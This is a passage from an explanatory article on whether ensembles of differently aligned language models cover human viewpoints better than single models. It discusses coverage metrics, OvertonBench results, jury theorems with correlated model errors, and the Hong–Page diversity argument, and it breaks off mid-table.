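# When combining differently aligned AI models improves coverage of human values

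## What it means to cover human values, and how coverage is measured

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. Developers train it in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection of books, web pages and other writing, and it picks up facts, styles and many opinions. Later training makes some kinds of answer more likely than others. Value tuning is the part of this later training that makes a model favour certain values, norms or viewpoints. In a common version, people compare pairs of answers, and training then makes answers like the preferred ones more likely.

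People disagree about values, but alignment usually produces a single model for all of them. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) object that this fits the model to an average preference and treats the differences between people as noise. One possible remedy is to tune several models to different values and combine them. The models can vote, so that the most common answer wins. A program can average the probabilities that the models give to each possible answer, with equal or unequal weights. Another model can summarise all the answers in one text. A router can send each question to whichever model seems best suited to it. Or the models can debate, criticising each other's answers before a judge or a rule settles the final one.

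Whether any of these combinations represents people's values better than its best single member depends on how "represent" is defined, and there are at least three possible definitions.

### Three forms of pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues distinguish correct answers from reasonable ones. An answer is correct if evidence can conclusively verify it or if the overwhelming majority of people across backgrounds would agree with it. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant swaths of the population agree with it. All the reasonable answers to a question make up its Overton window, a term from political science for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Coverage of values concerns these reasonable answers, whereas jury theorems, which state when a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, concern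 correct ones.

On this basis Sorensen and colleagues define three forms of pluralism:

- A model has Overton pluralism if its response presents every answer in the window.
- It has steerable pluralism if, when a user requests a particular perspective, the response faithfully reflects that perspective.
- It has distributional pluralism, relative to some population, if it gives each answer as often as that population does.

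Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, illustrate all three with an invented question about whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Suppose half of residents want a broad expansion, 30% want an expansion with exemptions and 20% want no change. An Overton-pluralistic response sets out all three positions. A steerable model, told to put people with limited mobility first, answers according to that priority. A distributionally pluralistic model, asked many times, gives the three answers 50%, 30% and 20% of the time.

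Some ways of combining models suit these aims better than others. If the member models split as the residents do, a vote returns "expand broadly" every time, which satisfies neither the Overton nor the distributional definition. Averaging probabilities is a natural way to meet the distributional definition, while summarising suits the Overton definition and routing suits the steerable one. A combination can therefore meet one definition but not another, so calling it "more pluralistic" means little without specifying the definition.

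Each form also has a weakness. An Overton response can create false balance by giving a fringe position the same standing as a well-supported one. Steering requires someone to decide which perspectives are acceptable, and steering by a broad label such as nationality invites stereotypes. A distributional model repeats a harmful opinion as often as the population voices it. Distributional scores can also hide large errors. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, two groups of equal size choose option A with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and a model swaps the two. Its overall distribution still matches the population's 50–50 split exactly, even though it misrepresents both groups.

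### Coverage, validity and marginal coverage

Coverage is a way of scoring the Overton form. Let H be the set of viewpoints that people in some reference group hold on a question, and M the set of viewpoints in a model's output. The bars | | count the members of a set, and ∩ picks out what two sets share. Then:

coverage = |M ∩ H| / |H|

validity = |M ∩ H| / |M|

Coverage is the share of a reference group's viewpoints that appear in the output. Validity is the share of the output's viewpoints that people in the group hold. Wu and Bodhwani insist on reporting both, because a model can easily get high coverage by listing everything. If people hold five views and a model lists those five plus fifteen that nobody holds, its coverage is 1 and its validity is 5/20, or 0.25. They also call for removing duplicates, since a model that restates one position in four ways can appear to offer four positions.

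Both problems have occurred in practice. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained a small model with a reward for covering human perspectives and a smaller reward for keeping its own perspectives distinct. When they removed the distinctness reward, responses kept growing longer during training. The extra length did not improve coverage. On test questions with five human perspectives, the coverage measure was 53.9 without the distinctness reward and 54.6 with it.

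Increasing the randomness of a model's output shows the trade-off between coverage and validity more directly. Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, compared the output of five open models with human responses on three creative tasks: uses for a rope, lists of unrelated words, and Harry Potter fan fiction. They counted a human response as covered if some model response lay close to it in a numerical representation of meaning. On the rope task, more random sampling raised average coverage from 0.21 to 0.50 and lowered their equivalent of validity from 0.97 to 0.92. The gain in coverage seems worth the loss in validity. A validity slightly below 1 need not be a fault, since even a fresh sample of human answers scored only 0.90, because any finite reference sample misses some things that people say.

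For combinations a third quantity matters more. The marginal coverage of a model is the coverage it adds to a pool that already has other members. With P for the set of viewpoints already in the pool, and ∪ for the union of two sets:

marginal coverage of M given P = coverage(P ∪ M) − coverage(P)

A model's marginal coverage can never be negative, because adding a model removes nothing from the pool. It also shrinks or stays the same as the pool grows, because earlier members may already cover what the model would add. When Yang and colleagues pooled their models one at a time, later models reached few human responses that earlier ones had missed. The full pool still covered less than a single human sample, even though it contained more responses. Their tasks concern imagination rather than values, and their models are small by current standards, so the size of the shortfall may differ for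 values or for larger models.

### What the pool contains and what the answer delivers

Suppose 40% of people hold view A on some question, 25% hold B, 15% hold C, 12% hold D and 8% hold E. Model 1's answers express A and B, model 2's express A, B and C, and model 3's express only D.

| | Views | Coverage | Share of people whose view appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | A, B | 2/5 | 65% |
| Model 2 | A, B, C | 3/5 | 80% |
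| Model 3 | D | 1/5 | 12% |
| All three pooled | A, B, C, D | 4/5 | 92% |
| Only views from at least two models | A, B | 2/5 | 65% |

The pool covers four of the five views, one more than its best member, model 2. Model 1 adds nothing to model 2's coverage, even though it covers twice as many views as model 3. Model 3 has the lowest coverage of the three but is the only one that adds a view to model 2. Selecting the two models with the highest individual coverage would give models 1 and 2, which together cover only the views that model 2 covers alone.

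Pool coverage is the coverage of all the members' outputs taken together. Users read only a final answer, which some rule produces from those outputs, and output coverage is the coverage of that answer. If the rule keeps only the views that appear in at least two models' outputs, the final answer contains A and B. Output coverage is then 2/5, which is lower than the 3/5 that model 2, the best member, reaches alone, even though pool coverage is higher than 3/5.

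The two-model rule can filter out views that nobody holds. If model 3 had also voiced such a view, F, the pool's validity would have dropped to 4/5, and the rule would have removed F. This filtering is sensible when a question has one right answer and a lone dissenting answer is probably a mistake. On a question of values, however, the rule also discards C and D, which only one model supplies, and including such views is the reason for combining models.

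View E stays missing whatever rule combines the models. Wu and Bodhwani point out more generally that reweighting cannot recover a perspective absent from the components. The one apparent exception is a summarising model that learned about E in pretraining and adds it to the summary. That model is acting as a fourth member, and a fair comparison would count it as one.

### OvertonBench

To apply these definitions to real opinions, a researcher has to find out which viewpoints exist and whether a given text represents them. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, do both by asking people. Their benchmark, OvertonBench, uses responses from 1,208 people in the United States, a sample representative by age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Fifteen of its sixty questions are about politics, such as gun control and tariffs, and forty-five are about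 everyday values, such as whether piracy is theft or whether children should look after their parents in old age. Each participant answered three questions, so each question had about sixty participants. For each question, participants wrote a short statement of their own view, rated answers from eight language models from 1 to 5 for how well each represented that view, and voted agree, disagree or neutral on at least ten statements by other participants.

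An algorithm adapted from Pol.is, a platform for large online discussions, groups people who vote alike into clusters, and each cluster is treated as a viewpoint. The algorithm chooses the number of clusters separately for each question. A model's answer covers a cluster if the members' ratings of that answer average at least 4 ("mostly represented"). The model's score on a question is the fraction of clusters it covers, and its OvertonScore is the average over all questions. A weighted version weights each cluster by its number of members.

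The clusters seem to track real differences. Participants approved 85% of the statements they saw from their own cluster and 49% of those from other clusters. The 49% approval rate also means that the boundaries between clusters are blurry.

In a poster, Poole-Dayan and colleagues give the example of a question on carbon emissions, with 60 people grouped into three clusters by their views: 49 want strict rules, 3 want regulation balanced against economic cost, and 8 would let companies emit. The answer from OpenAI's o4-mini argued for strict rules and covered only the group of 49. Its unweighted score was 1/3, because it covered one of the three clusters, and its weighted score was 0.82, because it covered 49 of the 60 people. The answer from Meta's Llama 4 Maverick recommended a balanced approach and covered only the group of 3, so it scored 1/3 unweighted and 0.05 weighted.

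Together, these two answers cover two of the three clusters and 87% of the people, more than either answer covers alone. The group of 8 remains uncovered, and none of the other six models covered it either. Llama's middle position satisfied the people who already held that position, but it did not make the 49 or the 8 feel represented. Merging answers by blending opposed views into a compromise may likewise produce a third view that represents neither of the original two.

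After a statistical adjustment for question difficulty, the eight models' scores across all sixty questions ranged from 0.350 for Google's Gemma 3-27B to 0.417 for DeepSeek V3. The paper's abstract gives this range as 0.35–0.41. Most of the differences between models are too small to distinguish from chance. The weighted scores average 0.48, below the 0.524 that a hypothetical model would score by covering only the largest cluster on every question. Only DeepSeek V3, at 0.530, scores higher than that.

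### Scores for a pool, and newer scores

Poole-Dayan and colleagues also score all eight models as a pool, counting a cluster as covered if any of the eight answers reaches the threshold. The pool scores 0.687 unweighted and 0.768 weighted, compared with 0.433 and 0.530 for the best single model without the adjustment. This is probably the clearest measurement so far of how well several general-purpose models together cover viewpoints on questions of value. The gain is large, but the pool still misses nearly a third of the viewpoints.

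The figure is pool coverage. No participant read a merged answer, so the figure is a target for a combining rule and does not show that any rule reaches it. It also does not show that the gain comes from differences between the models. Each cluster had eight chances to give a high average rating, and in a cluster of one or two people a single generous rating is enough to produce one. Eight answers sampled from one model would also have covered more than one answer does. Because the study collected only one answer per model for each question, its data cannot separate the effect of using eight models from the effect of having eight attempts.

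Coverage varies widely between questions. On gun control, the participants fell into six clusters. o4-mini's answer covered two of them, which held 66% of the participants, and the other seven models covered none, so the pool of eight covers no more than o4-mini alone. Rankings also change with the subject. On the fifteen political questions, o4-mini scores highest and DeepSeek V3 lowest, while on the everyday questions DeepSeek V3 comes first and o4-mini second from last. This is some evidence that the best member of a panel depends on the topic, although with only fifteen political questions the pattern could be partly luck.

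The eight models that people rated all date from the first half of 2025 or earlier. Only a language model, standing in for human raters, has scored newer ones. Using Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, Poole-Dayan and colleagues obtained 0.348 for Grok 4, 0.327 for GPT-5.1 and 0.188 for Gemini 3 Pro on the political questions, where o4-mini has 0.362. The judge's ranking of models is close to the human ranking (rank correlation 0.88), but it overrated Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 0.10, as large as many of the gaps between models.

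Fu and colleagues used an adjusted version of the benchmark and a different judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5.4, explicitly instructed to give several perspectives, scored 0.441. A much smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, scored 0.428 after they trained it for coverage. Modular Pluralism, a system in which one model summarises comments from several community models (small models each further trained on one community's texts), scored 0.389. The judges and set-ups differ too much to compare these scores directly with the human ratings, but the scores are no evidence that a newer or larger model comes close to full coverage on its own.

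### Who decides which views count

Each of these scores depends on H, the reference set, which someone has to define. Sorensen and colleagues require that the evidence on a view be inconclusive or that significant swaths of the population support it, and they allow additional restrictions imposed from above, for example for safety. OvertonBench derives H from participants' votes using an algorithm. This keeps the researchers' politics out of the list of viewpoints, but it also lets in views that hardly meet Sorensen and colleagues' definition. On the question about diversity programmes, one of the four clusters contained only one participant (1.7%), yet covering that person's view earns a quarter of the unweighted score. The researchers did choose the questions, and they excluded political ones on which a pilot study had found near-consensus, so the scores measure performance on questions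 that divide Americans.

Other choices give very different numbers. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) measures coverage of the values relevant to particular clinical cases and finds an average of 0.86, about twice what models score on OvertonBench. Its test is easier because a model only has to mention a relevant value, while OvertonBench requires that the people who hold a view feel represented. When the same study weighted values by physicians' choices and scored how much emphasis each received, the average was 0.62, compared with 0.85 for mention alone. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) builds its reference set from separate claims drawn from real online discussions. It finds that coverage drops when users reveal their own beliefs, so the score depends on how the user asks the question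 even when H is fixed.

There is also disagreement about whether more coverage is always better. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) points out that OvertonScore can only rise as a response includes more perspectives, even though adding one group's perspective may lower another group's approval and long responses are harder to read. The formula does rule out a fall, but the measured score may still drop because it depends on people's ratings. A participant who gives 4 to an answer that argues their side might give 3 once the other side has equal space. If so, a summary of all the answers in a pool could lose clusters that the separate answers had covered, and only ratings of the merged text would reveal the loss.

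The choice of population is the least explored part of measuring coverage. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed work available up to October 2026 and found four studies of Overton pluralism that specified both an objective and a human reference group. All four used a general population, and none measured coverage separately for a country or social group. If a panel of models covers most of what Americans think about parenting or religion, we still don't know how well it covers the range of views among, for example, American Muslims or Indonesians.

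## Majority voting: jury theorems and correlated errors

The main argument for combining models by majority vote comes from jury theorems. These theorems assume that voters err independently, but language models' errors are far from independent. The theorems also assume that a correct answer exists, which is often doubtful for questions of value.

### Condorcet's theorem

The French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet published the first jury theorem in 1785. A group chooses between two options, one correct and one incorrect, under two assumptions:

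- Competence: every voter has the same probability p of choosing the correct option, and p is greater than 1/2.
- Independence: whether one voter is right gives no information about whether another is.

If the number of voters n is odd, so that ties cannot occur, the probability that the majority is right is

P(n) = Σ C(n, m) · p^m · (1 − p)^(n − m), summed over m from (n + 1)/2 to n

Here m is the number of voters who are right, and C(n, m) is the number of ways to pick m voters out of n. Under the two assumptions, P(n) rises and approaches 1 as n grows.

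If each voter is right 70% of the time, three voters are all right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right with probability 0.78. With nine voters, this rises to 0.90. Adding two voters changes the result only when the existing majority leads by a single vote and both new voters oppose it. When each voter is right more than half the time, these changes correct a wrong majority more often than they overturn a right one, so larger groups do better. When each voter is right less than half the time, larger groups do worse.

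Later versions of the jury theorem relax its assumptions. *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (Karge, 2026) lists extensions to more than two options and to voters of unequal accuracy whose average accuracy exceeds 1/2. It also adds a version in which agents can abstain. After practice rounds with feedback, an agent votes only if it is confident enough that it is right more than half the time. This removes weak voters, but the proof still assumes that the agents' private judgements are independent.

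When voters differ in accuracy, the majority of a large group is still almost certain to be right, but a small group may do worse than its best member. Suppose three independent voters have accuracies of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7. Their majority is right with probability 0.87, because the two weaker voters are sometimes both wrong and outvote the strongest. The best rule for independent voters gives each a weight of log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the voter's accuracy. Here the strongest voter outweighs the other two together and so decides alone.

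### Votes with a common cause

Votes can be correlated even when the voters never communicate. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann point out that such voters may still have seen the same evidence, learned the same concepts and methods, or worked in the same noisy room. If one of them is right, the shared evidence was probably good, so the others are more likely to be right too, and errors are correlated in the same way. For language models, overlapping training data is an obvious candidate for such a common cause.

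A simple example shows how much this matters. Suppose that with probability c all voters copy one source, which is right with probability p, and that otherwise they vote independently. Any two voters are then both right with probability cp + (1 − c)p². This exceeds the independent value p² by c·p(1 − p), and since p(1 − p) is the variance of a single vote, the error correlation is exactly c. The majority is right with probability

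c·p + (1 − c)·P(n)

With p = 0.7 and c = 0.39, a majority vote of nine is correct with probability 0.82, compared with 0.90 if the voters were independent. Adding more voters can't raise this above 0.88, because 39% of the time the panel is only as accurate as its one source, which is correct with probability 0.7.

Common causes can also work through the questions. Suppose that two questions in three are easy, so that each voter is right 90% of the time, and one in three is misleading, so that each voter is right only 30% of the time. The voters decide independently on every question. Their average accuracy is again 0.7 and their error correlation, taken over all questions, is 0.38, almost the same as in the copying example. The results are quite different:

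| Number of voters | Independent | Copying, c = 0.39 | One question in three misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Limit for very large panels | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.67 |

In the last column, nine voters do no better than one, and a very large panel does worse. The majority vote of a large panel is right on nearly every easy question and wrong on nearly every misleading one.

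This example also illustrates what Dietrich and Spiekermann call the fundamental tension between independence and competence. To make the votes independent, one has to hold their common causes fixed, including whether the question is misleading. But once those are fixed, voters will be wrong more often than right on some questions. Each assumption is plausible separately, but the two are rarely plausible under the same description of the problem.

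Their own theorem replaces competence with a weaker condition, that accuracy is above 1/2 by any given amount at least as often as it is below 1/2 by that amount. Under this condition, larger groups are at least as reliable as smaller ones, but their reliability approaches a limit below 1 unless voters are better than chance on every question. The limit is the probability that the shared circumstances make voters more likely to be right than wrong, plus half the probability that they make both equally likely. The copying example meets the condition, and its limit is 0.88. The misleading-question example does not, because an accuracy of 0.3 is common and one of 0.7 never occurs. In that example, the majority becomes less reliable as the panel grows beyond a certain size.

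*The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech and Correlated Votes* (Ladha 1991; published as an article in 1992) showed that majority votes in large groups still approach certainty of being correct if the average correlation between voters is small enough. Kaniovski (2008) proved two theorems for voters of equal accuracy. In one, positive correlation lowers the majority's accuracy, and adding voters can be harmful until the group reaches a certain size. The other identifies a family of cases in which correlation does not affect accuracy. So the average correlation alone does not determine a majority's accuracy.

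### The effective number of votes

Correlation is easier to interpret when converted into a number of votes. For k voters whose votes have equal variance v and an average pairwise correlation φ, the variance of their average vote is v(1 + (k − 1)φ)/k. For n independent voters it is v/n. Setting the two equal gives a formula that the statistician Leslie Kish developed for surveys:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

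Nine voters with φ = 0.39 have n_eff = 9/4.12, or about 2.2 effective votes. As k grows, n_eff approaches 1/φ, which is about 2.6 here. Once the panel has five or six voters, more of the same kind add almost nothing.

The formula describes the variance of an average, not the accuracy of a majority vote. With nine voters, the copying example and the misleading-question example both have about 2.2 effective votes, but their majorities are right 82% and 70% of the time, respectively. So a panel with about two effective votes can be considerably more accurate than two voters, or no more accurate than one.

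The effective number does give a guarantee when it is high enough. By a standard inequality (Cantelli's), a majority is certain to be more accurate than a single voter if

n_eff > (p / (p − 1/2))²

For p = 0.7 the threshold is 12.25 effective votes, and for p = 0.9 it is about 5. A lower threshold would not work in general, as an example with an opinion leader and p = 0.7 shows. Each of the other voters copies the leader with probability r, independently of the rest. If the leader is wrong, another voter is right with probability (1 − r)p. At r = 0.25 this is 0.525, so a very large panel outvotes a mistaken leader and is almost always right. At r = 0.30 it is 0.49, so a very large panel is wrong whenever the leader is, and is right only 70% of the time. The ceiling on effective votes is 16 in the first case, above the threshold, and 11 in the second, below it. Below the threshold, whether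 voting helps depends on how the errors are arranged, and only a test can show whether it does.

### How correlated language models are

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Kohli tested them on 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, the models decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, they choose the more plausible of two explanations. A hundred people had labelled each item, and a model counted as wrong if it disagreed with the most common label. Kohli also tested the panel on RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two responses and the labels are fixed.

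To estimate how independent voting would have affected the results, Kohli simulated panels in which each model kept its typical mistakes but voted independently of the others. The simulation adjusted for how much people disagreed about each item.

| Dataset | Effective votes out of 9 | Best single model | Majority vote | Simulated independent vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
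| SNLI | 2.35 | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

The panel beat its best member only on MNLI, by 0.2 percentage points, which is within the noise. On the same dataset, all nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent votes would have produced fewer than one such item. Even when all nine gave the same label, it was wrong 9% of the time. Removing one model raised the panel's accuracy in six of the nine possible cases, and removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised it by 1.3 points.

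Choosing models from different companies did little to reduce correlated errors. The average correlation on MNLI was 0.39, and it was only 0.05 higher for pairs from the same company than for pairs from different companies. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and raising the sampling temperature changed almost nothing. Asking the models to reason step by step increased the correlation to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

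For comparison, Kohli estimated 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes for panels of ten human annotators. The comparison probably overstates the difference between people and models. The human votes came from the same pool of labels that defined the right answer, so on a two-option item at least half of the annotators are right by definition, whereas all nine models can be wrong together. Kohli also drew a new sample of ten labels for each item, so the figure does not describe a fixed group of people labeling the whole dataset.

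More complex ways of combining the votes did not help much. Kohli tried Dawid–Skene, which estimates each judge's typical mistakes from the pattern of agreement without seeing the right answers, and a vote that gives more weight to more accurate judges. At best these closed 11% of the gap between the actual panel and the simulated independent one. A third method, which chooses weights to offset correlated errors, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a plain majority on AlphaNLI. Kohli's conclusion that no weighting scheme could do better is too strong, because the effective number of votes does not limit accuracy. Still, the established methods failed on this panel even when they had access to correct answers.

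Better aggregation can solve a different problem, in which a few judges on a panel fail badly, for example by giving everything the top score or by producing output that a program misreads as zero. *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) addresses this by replacing the average of the judges' scores with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. In tests with artificially corrupted scores, this beat averaging for every type of corruption that pushed scores in a consistent direction. The method works because most judges are sound. In Kohli's data, the majority often makes the same errors, which a rule that relies on the majority cannot detect.

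Much larger samples of models show the same tendency. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared multiple-choice answers from 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard and 349 on Hugging Face's. They measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. On Helm the average was 60%, against 33% if models picked among the three wrong options at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard it was 42%, against 13%. Some agreement above chance is to be expected, since a tempting wrong option would attract even independent voters. But shared errors affect a vote largely regardless of why they occur. With fifteen voters, six right votes win if the nine wrong ones split evenly among three options, but lose if all nine go to the same one.

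Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models have more correlated errors, even after accounting for a shared developer and, where they knew it, a shared architecture. On Helm, a one-standard-deviation increase in either model's accuracy went with about 5 points more agreement on wrong answers, compared with 2 points for a shared developer. The strongest candidates for a panel therefore tend to make the most similar errors. The models in this study are old by now, but the trend gives no reason to expect newer ones to be more independent.

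### Panels that beat their best member and panels that don't

A panel can outperform its best judge even with few effective votes. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) had language models check product data for an online shop by judging whether a product description supports a claimed attribute, such as "colour: silver", contradicts it or leaves it open. They used seven models from different developers with three prompts each, for a total of 21 judges, on 12,726 products in four languages. The average error correlation was 0.36, so the 21 judges amounted to about 2.6 effective votes. The majority was still right on 95.2% of products, compared with 92.1% for the best single judge.

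Most of the benefit came from using different models. Three judges built from three models averaged 91.8%, while three built from one model with three prompts averaged 89.9%. Errors correlated at 0.53 between prompts for the same model and 0.34 between different models.

Part of the panel's lead may come from how Scarinci and colleagues set the reference labels. The program that generated the products also supplied a label for each, and where the panel's majority agreed with that label (88.9% of cases), they accepted it without human review. An expert audit of 400 such cases overturned 12. This suggests that about 2% of all the labels are mistakes that the panel shares, which were counted as correct answers for the panel. Correcting these labels would lower the panel's score to about 93%. If the best judge was right on half of those cases and shared the panel's mistake on the other half,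 its score would stay near 92%, and the lead would shrink from three points to one. The panel probably beat every member, but by less than the published margin.

Kohli's panel had nearly as many effective votes, so that number can't explain why the results differ, but the way the judges' errors overlapped might. In the product data, the average judge had an error rate of 12%, compared with 5% for the majority vote. On MNLI, voting helped less, with error rates of 32% for the average judge and 28% for the majority. The MNLI panel resembles the misleading-question example, in which most voters fail on the same items. In the product data, when one judge made a mistake, it seems that most of the others typically got that item right.

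On a legal benchmark, majority voting did worse than the best single model. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The majority vote scored 0.843, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, which Manrique and colleagues take to mean that the models collectively know the answers but that voting fails to bring them out. This is weak evidence, because 15 models guessing at random would include a right answer 98.7% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁵). There is better evidence that the models fail together, since those that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

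The vote also did much better than a typical member. The 15 models averaged 0.746, and the vote beat all but four of them. Miller (1994), in *Information, Individual Errors, and Collective Performance*, found the same pattern in people. He took 127 multiple-choice tests that university students had taken and scored the most common answer to each question as the group's answer. The average student scored 0.617, the group 0.866 and the best student in each class 0.921. The group typically ranked third in the class, even though some trick questions led many students to the same wrong option.

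So a vote reliably beats the average member but only sometimes beats the best one. The comparison that matters depends on whether one can tell in advance which member is best. For Colombian law this is fairly clear, because Gemini's lead over every other model on the benchmark is statistically significant. Without such a test, a vote protects against picking a poor model by accident. Questions of value usually have no answer key that could be used to find the best member.

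### What a majority vote does to questions of value

Dietrich and Spiekermann say the central philosophical commitment of jury theorems is that correct answers exist. They think moral and political questions can meet this condition, because a vote on them can be right or wrong if there are moral facts, or if a society has already settled on a standard by some agreed procedure. They add that political questions are often ambiguous. For example, voters in an election might be judging who would best promote the public good or who would best satisfy people's preferences, and these can have different answers. But where several views are all reasonable and no standard decides between them, the majority can't be right or wrong.

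One version of the theorem does allow for disagreement. In 1986 Miller proposed a model, restated in the 1994 paper, in which voters have conflicting interests and the correct choice differs from one voter to another. A voter's true interest is what that voter would prefer if fully informed, and competence is the probability of voting for it. If the two sides are equally competent, and better than chance, the side with more members will probably win, and the probability approaches 1 as the electorate grows. The expected vote is closer than the true division. With a majority share M and competence p, the expected share M* satisfies

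(M* − 1/2) / (M − 1/2) = 2(p − 1/2)

If 60% of voters belong to the majority and every voter votes for their true interest 80% of the time, the majority position gets 56% of the vote. Unequal competence can reverse the outcome. If majority members vote for their true interest only 60% of the time and minority members do so 90% of the time, the majority position gets 40% and loses.

Miller tested this with American survey data from 1984 and 1988. On 16 issues, he compared a simulated referendum, based on people's stated positions, with a simulated election in which the same people voted for whichever candidate they believed was closer to them. The election reversed the referendum's result on four issues. In all four, the majority had less than 55% support and the minority was better informed about the candidates. A panel of models could go wrong in the same way if some members express their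 assigned group's values more accurately than others.

Even when Miller's theorem works perfectly, the majority gets its way. This is a reasonable aim for an election, which must produce one decision, but a poor one for an answer meant to cover the views people hold, because the vote returns only one view, no matter how many models take part or how accurate they are.

Majority voting amplifies the more common answer, which helps it find facts but also suppresses disagreement. Suppose 60% of people hold view A and 40% hold view B, and each model independently expresses A or B with those probabilities. A single model gives view B 40% of the time, matching the population. A majority vote of nine models gives it 27% of the time, and a vote of 101 models about 2% of the time. Under Condorcet's theorem, B would be the wrong answer, and this decline would be a gain in accuracy.

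Correlation lowers pool coverage. The nine models would together express both views 99% of the time if they were independent, but only 60% of the time if they all copied one source with probability 0.39, as in the earlier example. Voting lowers output coverage whether or not the models are correlated, so more independent models would improve the pool, but the improvement would still be lost in a vote. Robust aggregation carries a similar risk, because a rule designed to limit the influence of a few deviant judges will also limit the influence of a model that faithfully represents a minority.

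Kohli's results also need care when applied to values, because they count an answer as an error whenever it differs from the most common of 100 human labels. In an invented example, some careful annotators would say that "a man is playing guitar on a stage" implies "a man is performing for an audience", while others would say he might be rehearsing. Such cases are frequent in the MNLI sample, where at least 80% of annotators agreed on only 179 of the 1,000 items. On the rest, a model that disagreed with the majority label may have sided with a sizeable minority, and Kohli acknowledges that the majority label may reflect a preference rather than a correct answer.

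However, minority readings can't be the whole explanation. The nine models had only 2.67 effective votes even on the 179 items where people largely agreed, and 1.99 on RewardBench, which has fixed labels, so they do share real mistakes. On the contested items they may also share interpretations, which would limit coverage just as much, because nine models with the same minority reading contribute only one view. None of these datasets measures how often models agree on values themselves.

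Voting may still have a limited use in value questions, because some of them have factual answers, such as whether anyone in a given group holds a certain view. A panel of models could vote on whether people hold each candidate view, then present every view that wins a majority. This would improve validity without making the majority choose between the views. Correlated errors remain a risk. If the models are all unfamiliar with the same community, they may vote out a view that its members hold, and nine votes that count as about two independent ones offer little protection against that.

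## Diverse problem solvers and the limits of the analogy with values

Another argument for combining models is that a mixed group finds better options to vote on, because its members look in different places. The best-known version of this argument comes from Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. People often cite it by the slogan "diversity trumps ability". It concerns cognitive diversity, meaning differences in how agents represent and search a problem. Models tuned to different values differ in another way, so much of the argument does not apply to them.

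### How the agents search

Hong and Page start with a set of possible solutions, such as designs for an engine, and a value function V that gives each solution a number, such as its fuel efficiency. Every agent looks for the solution with the highest V. Agents can differ in their perspective, which is how they represent the solutions, and in their heuristic, which is the rule for picking what to try next. An agent's perspective determines which solutions seem close together. Page (2007), in *Making the Difference*, illustrates this with a cook who wants to rescue a bland soup. The cook reaches for the cumin, notices the curry next to it and uses that instead. If the spice rack had been arranged by colour, the cook might have used cinnamon.

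An agent stops at a local optimum, a solution better than any other it considers from there. When agents take turns, each starting where the last stopped, the group stops only at a solution that is a local optimum for every member. A second agent therefore helps if it can improve on the solutions where the first stops.

*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives a small example of how this works. The original values are multiplied by four here to avoid fractions.

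| Starting point | Value | Agent 1 ends at | Agent 2 ends at | Agent 3 ends at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | B | A | B |
| B | 2 | B | C | B |
| C | 3 | D | C | C |
| D | 4 | D | D | D |
| Average value reached | | 3 | 2.75 | 2.75 |

Agent 1 is the best on its own, but it gets stuck at B, and so do any number of copies of it. If agents 1 and 2 take turns, they reach D from every starting point. From A, agent 1 moves to B, agent 2 moves to C, and agent 1 moves to D. Romaniega writes that a group can't outperform agent 1 in this example without including it, but this is a mistake, because agents 2 and 3 together always reach at least C and average 3.25.

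### The simulation

Hong and Page tested the idea on a circle of 2,000 points, each with a random value between 0 and 100. An agent is an ordered list of three different step sizes from 1 to 12, so there are 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 possible agents. An agent with the list (1, 4, 11) looks 1 point ahead, then 4, then 11, and moves whenever it finds a higher value. It stops when none of its three steps leads to a higher value. Its score is the average value it reaches from all 2,000 starting points.

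In a typical run the best agent scored 87.3 and the worst 84.3, so ability varied little. The ten best agents averaged 87.1 individually and reached 93.2 as a group. Ten agents picked at random averaged only 85.6 individually but reached 94.7 as a group. The averages over 50 runs show the same pattern:

| Agents in group | Largest step | Score of best agents | Score of random agents | Diversity of best agents | Diversity of random agents |
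|---|---|---|---|---|---|
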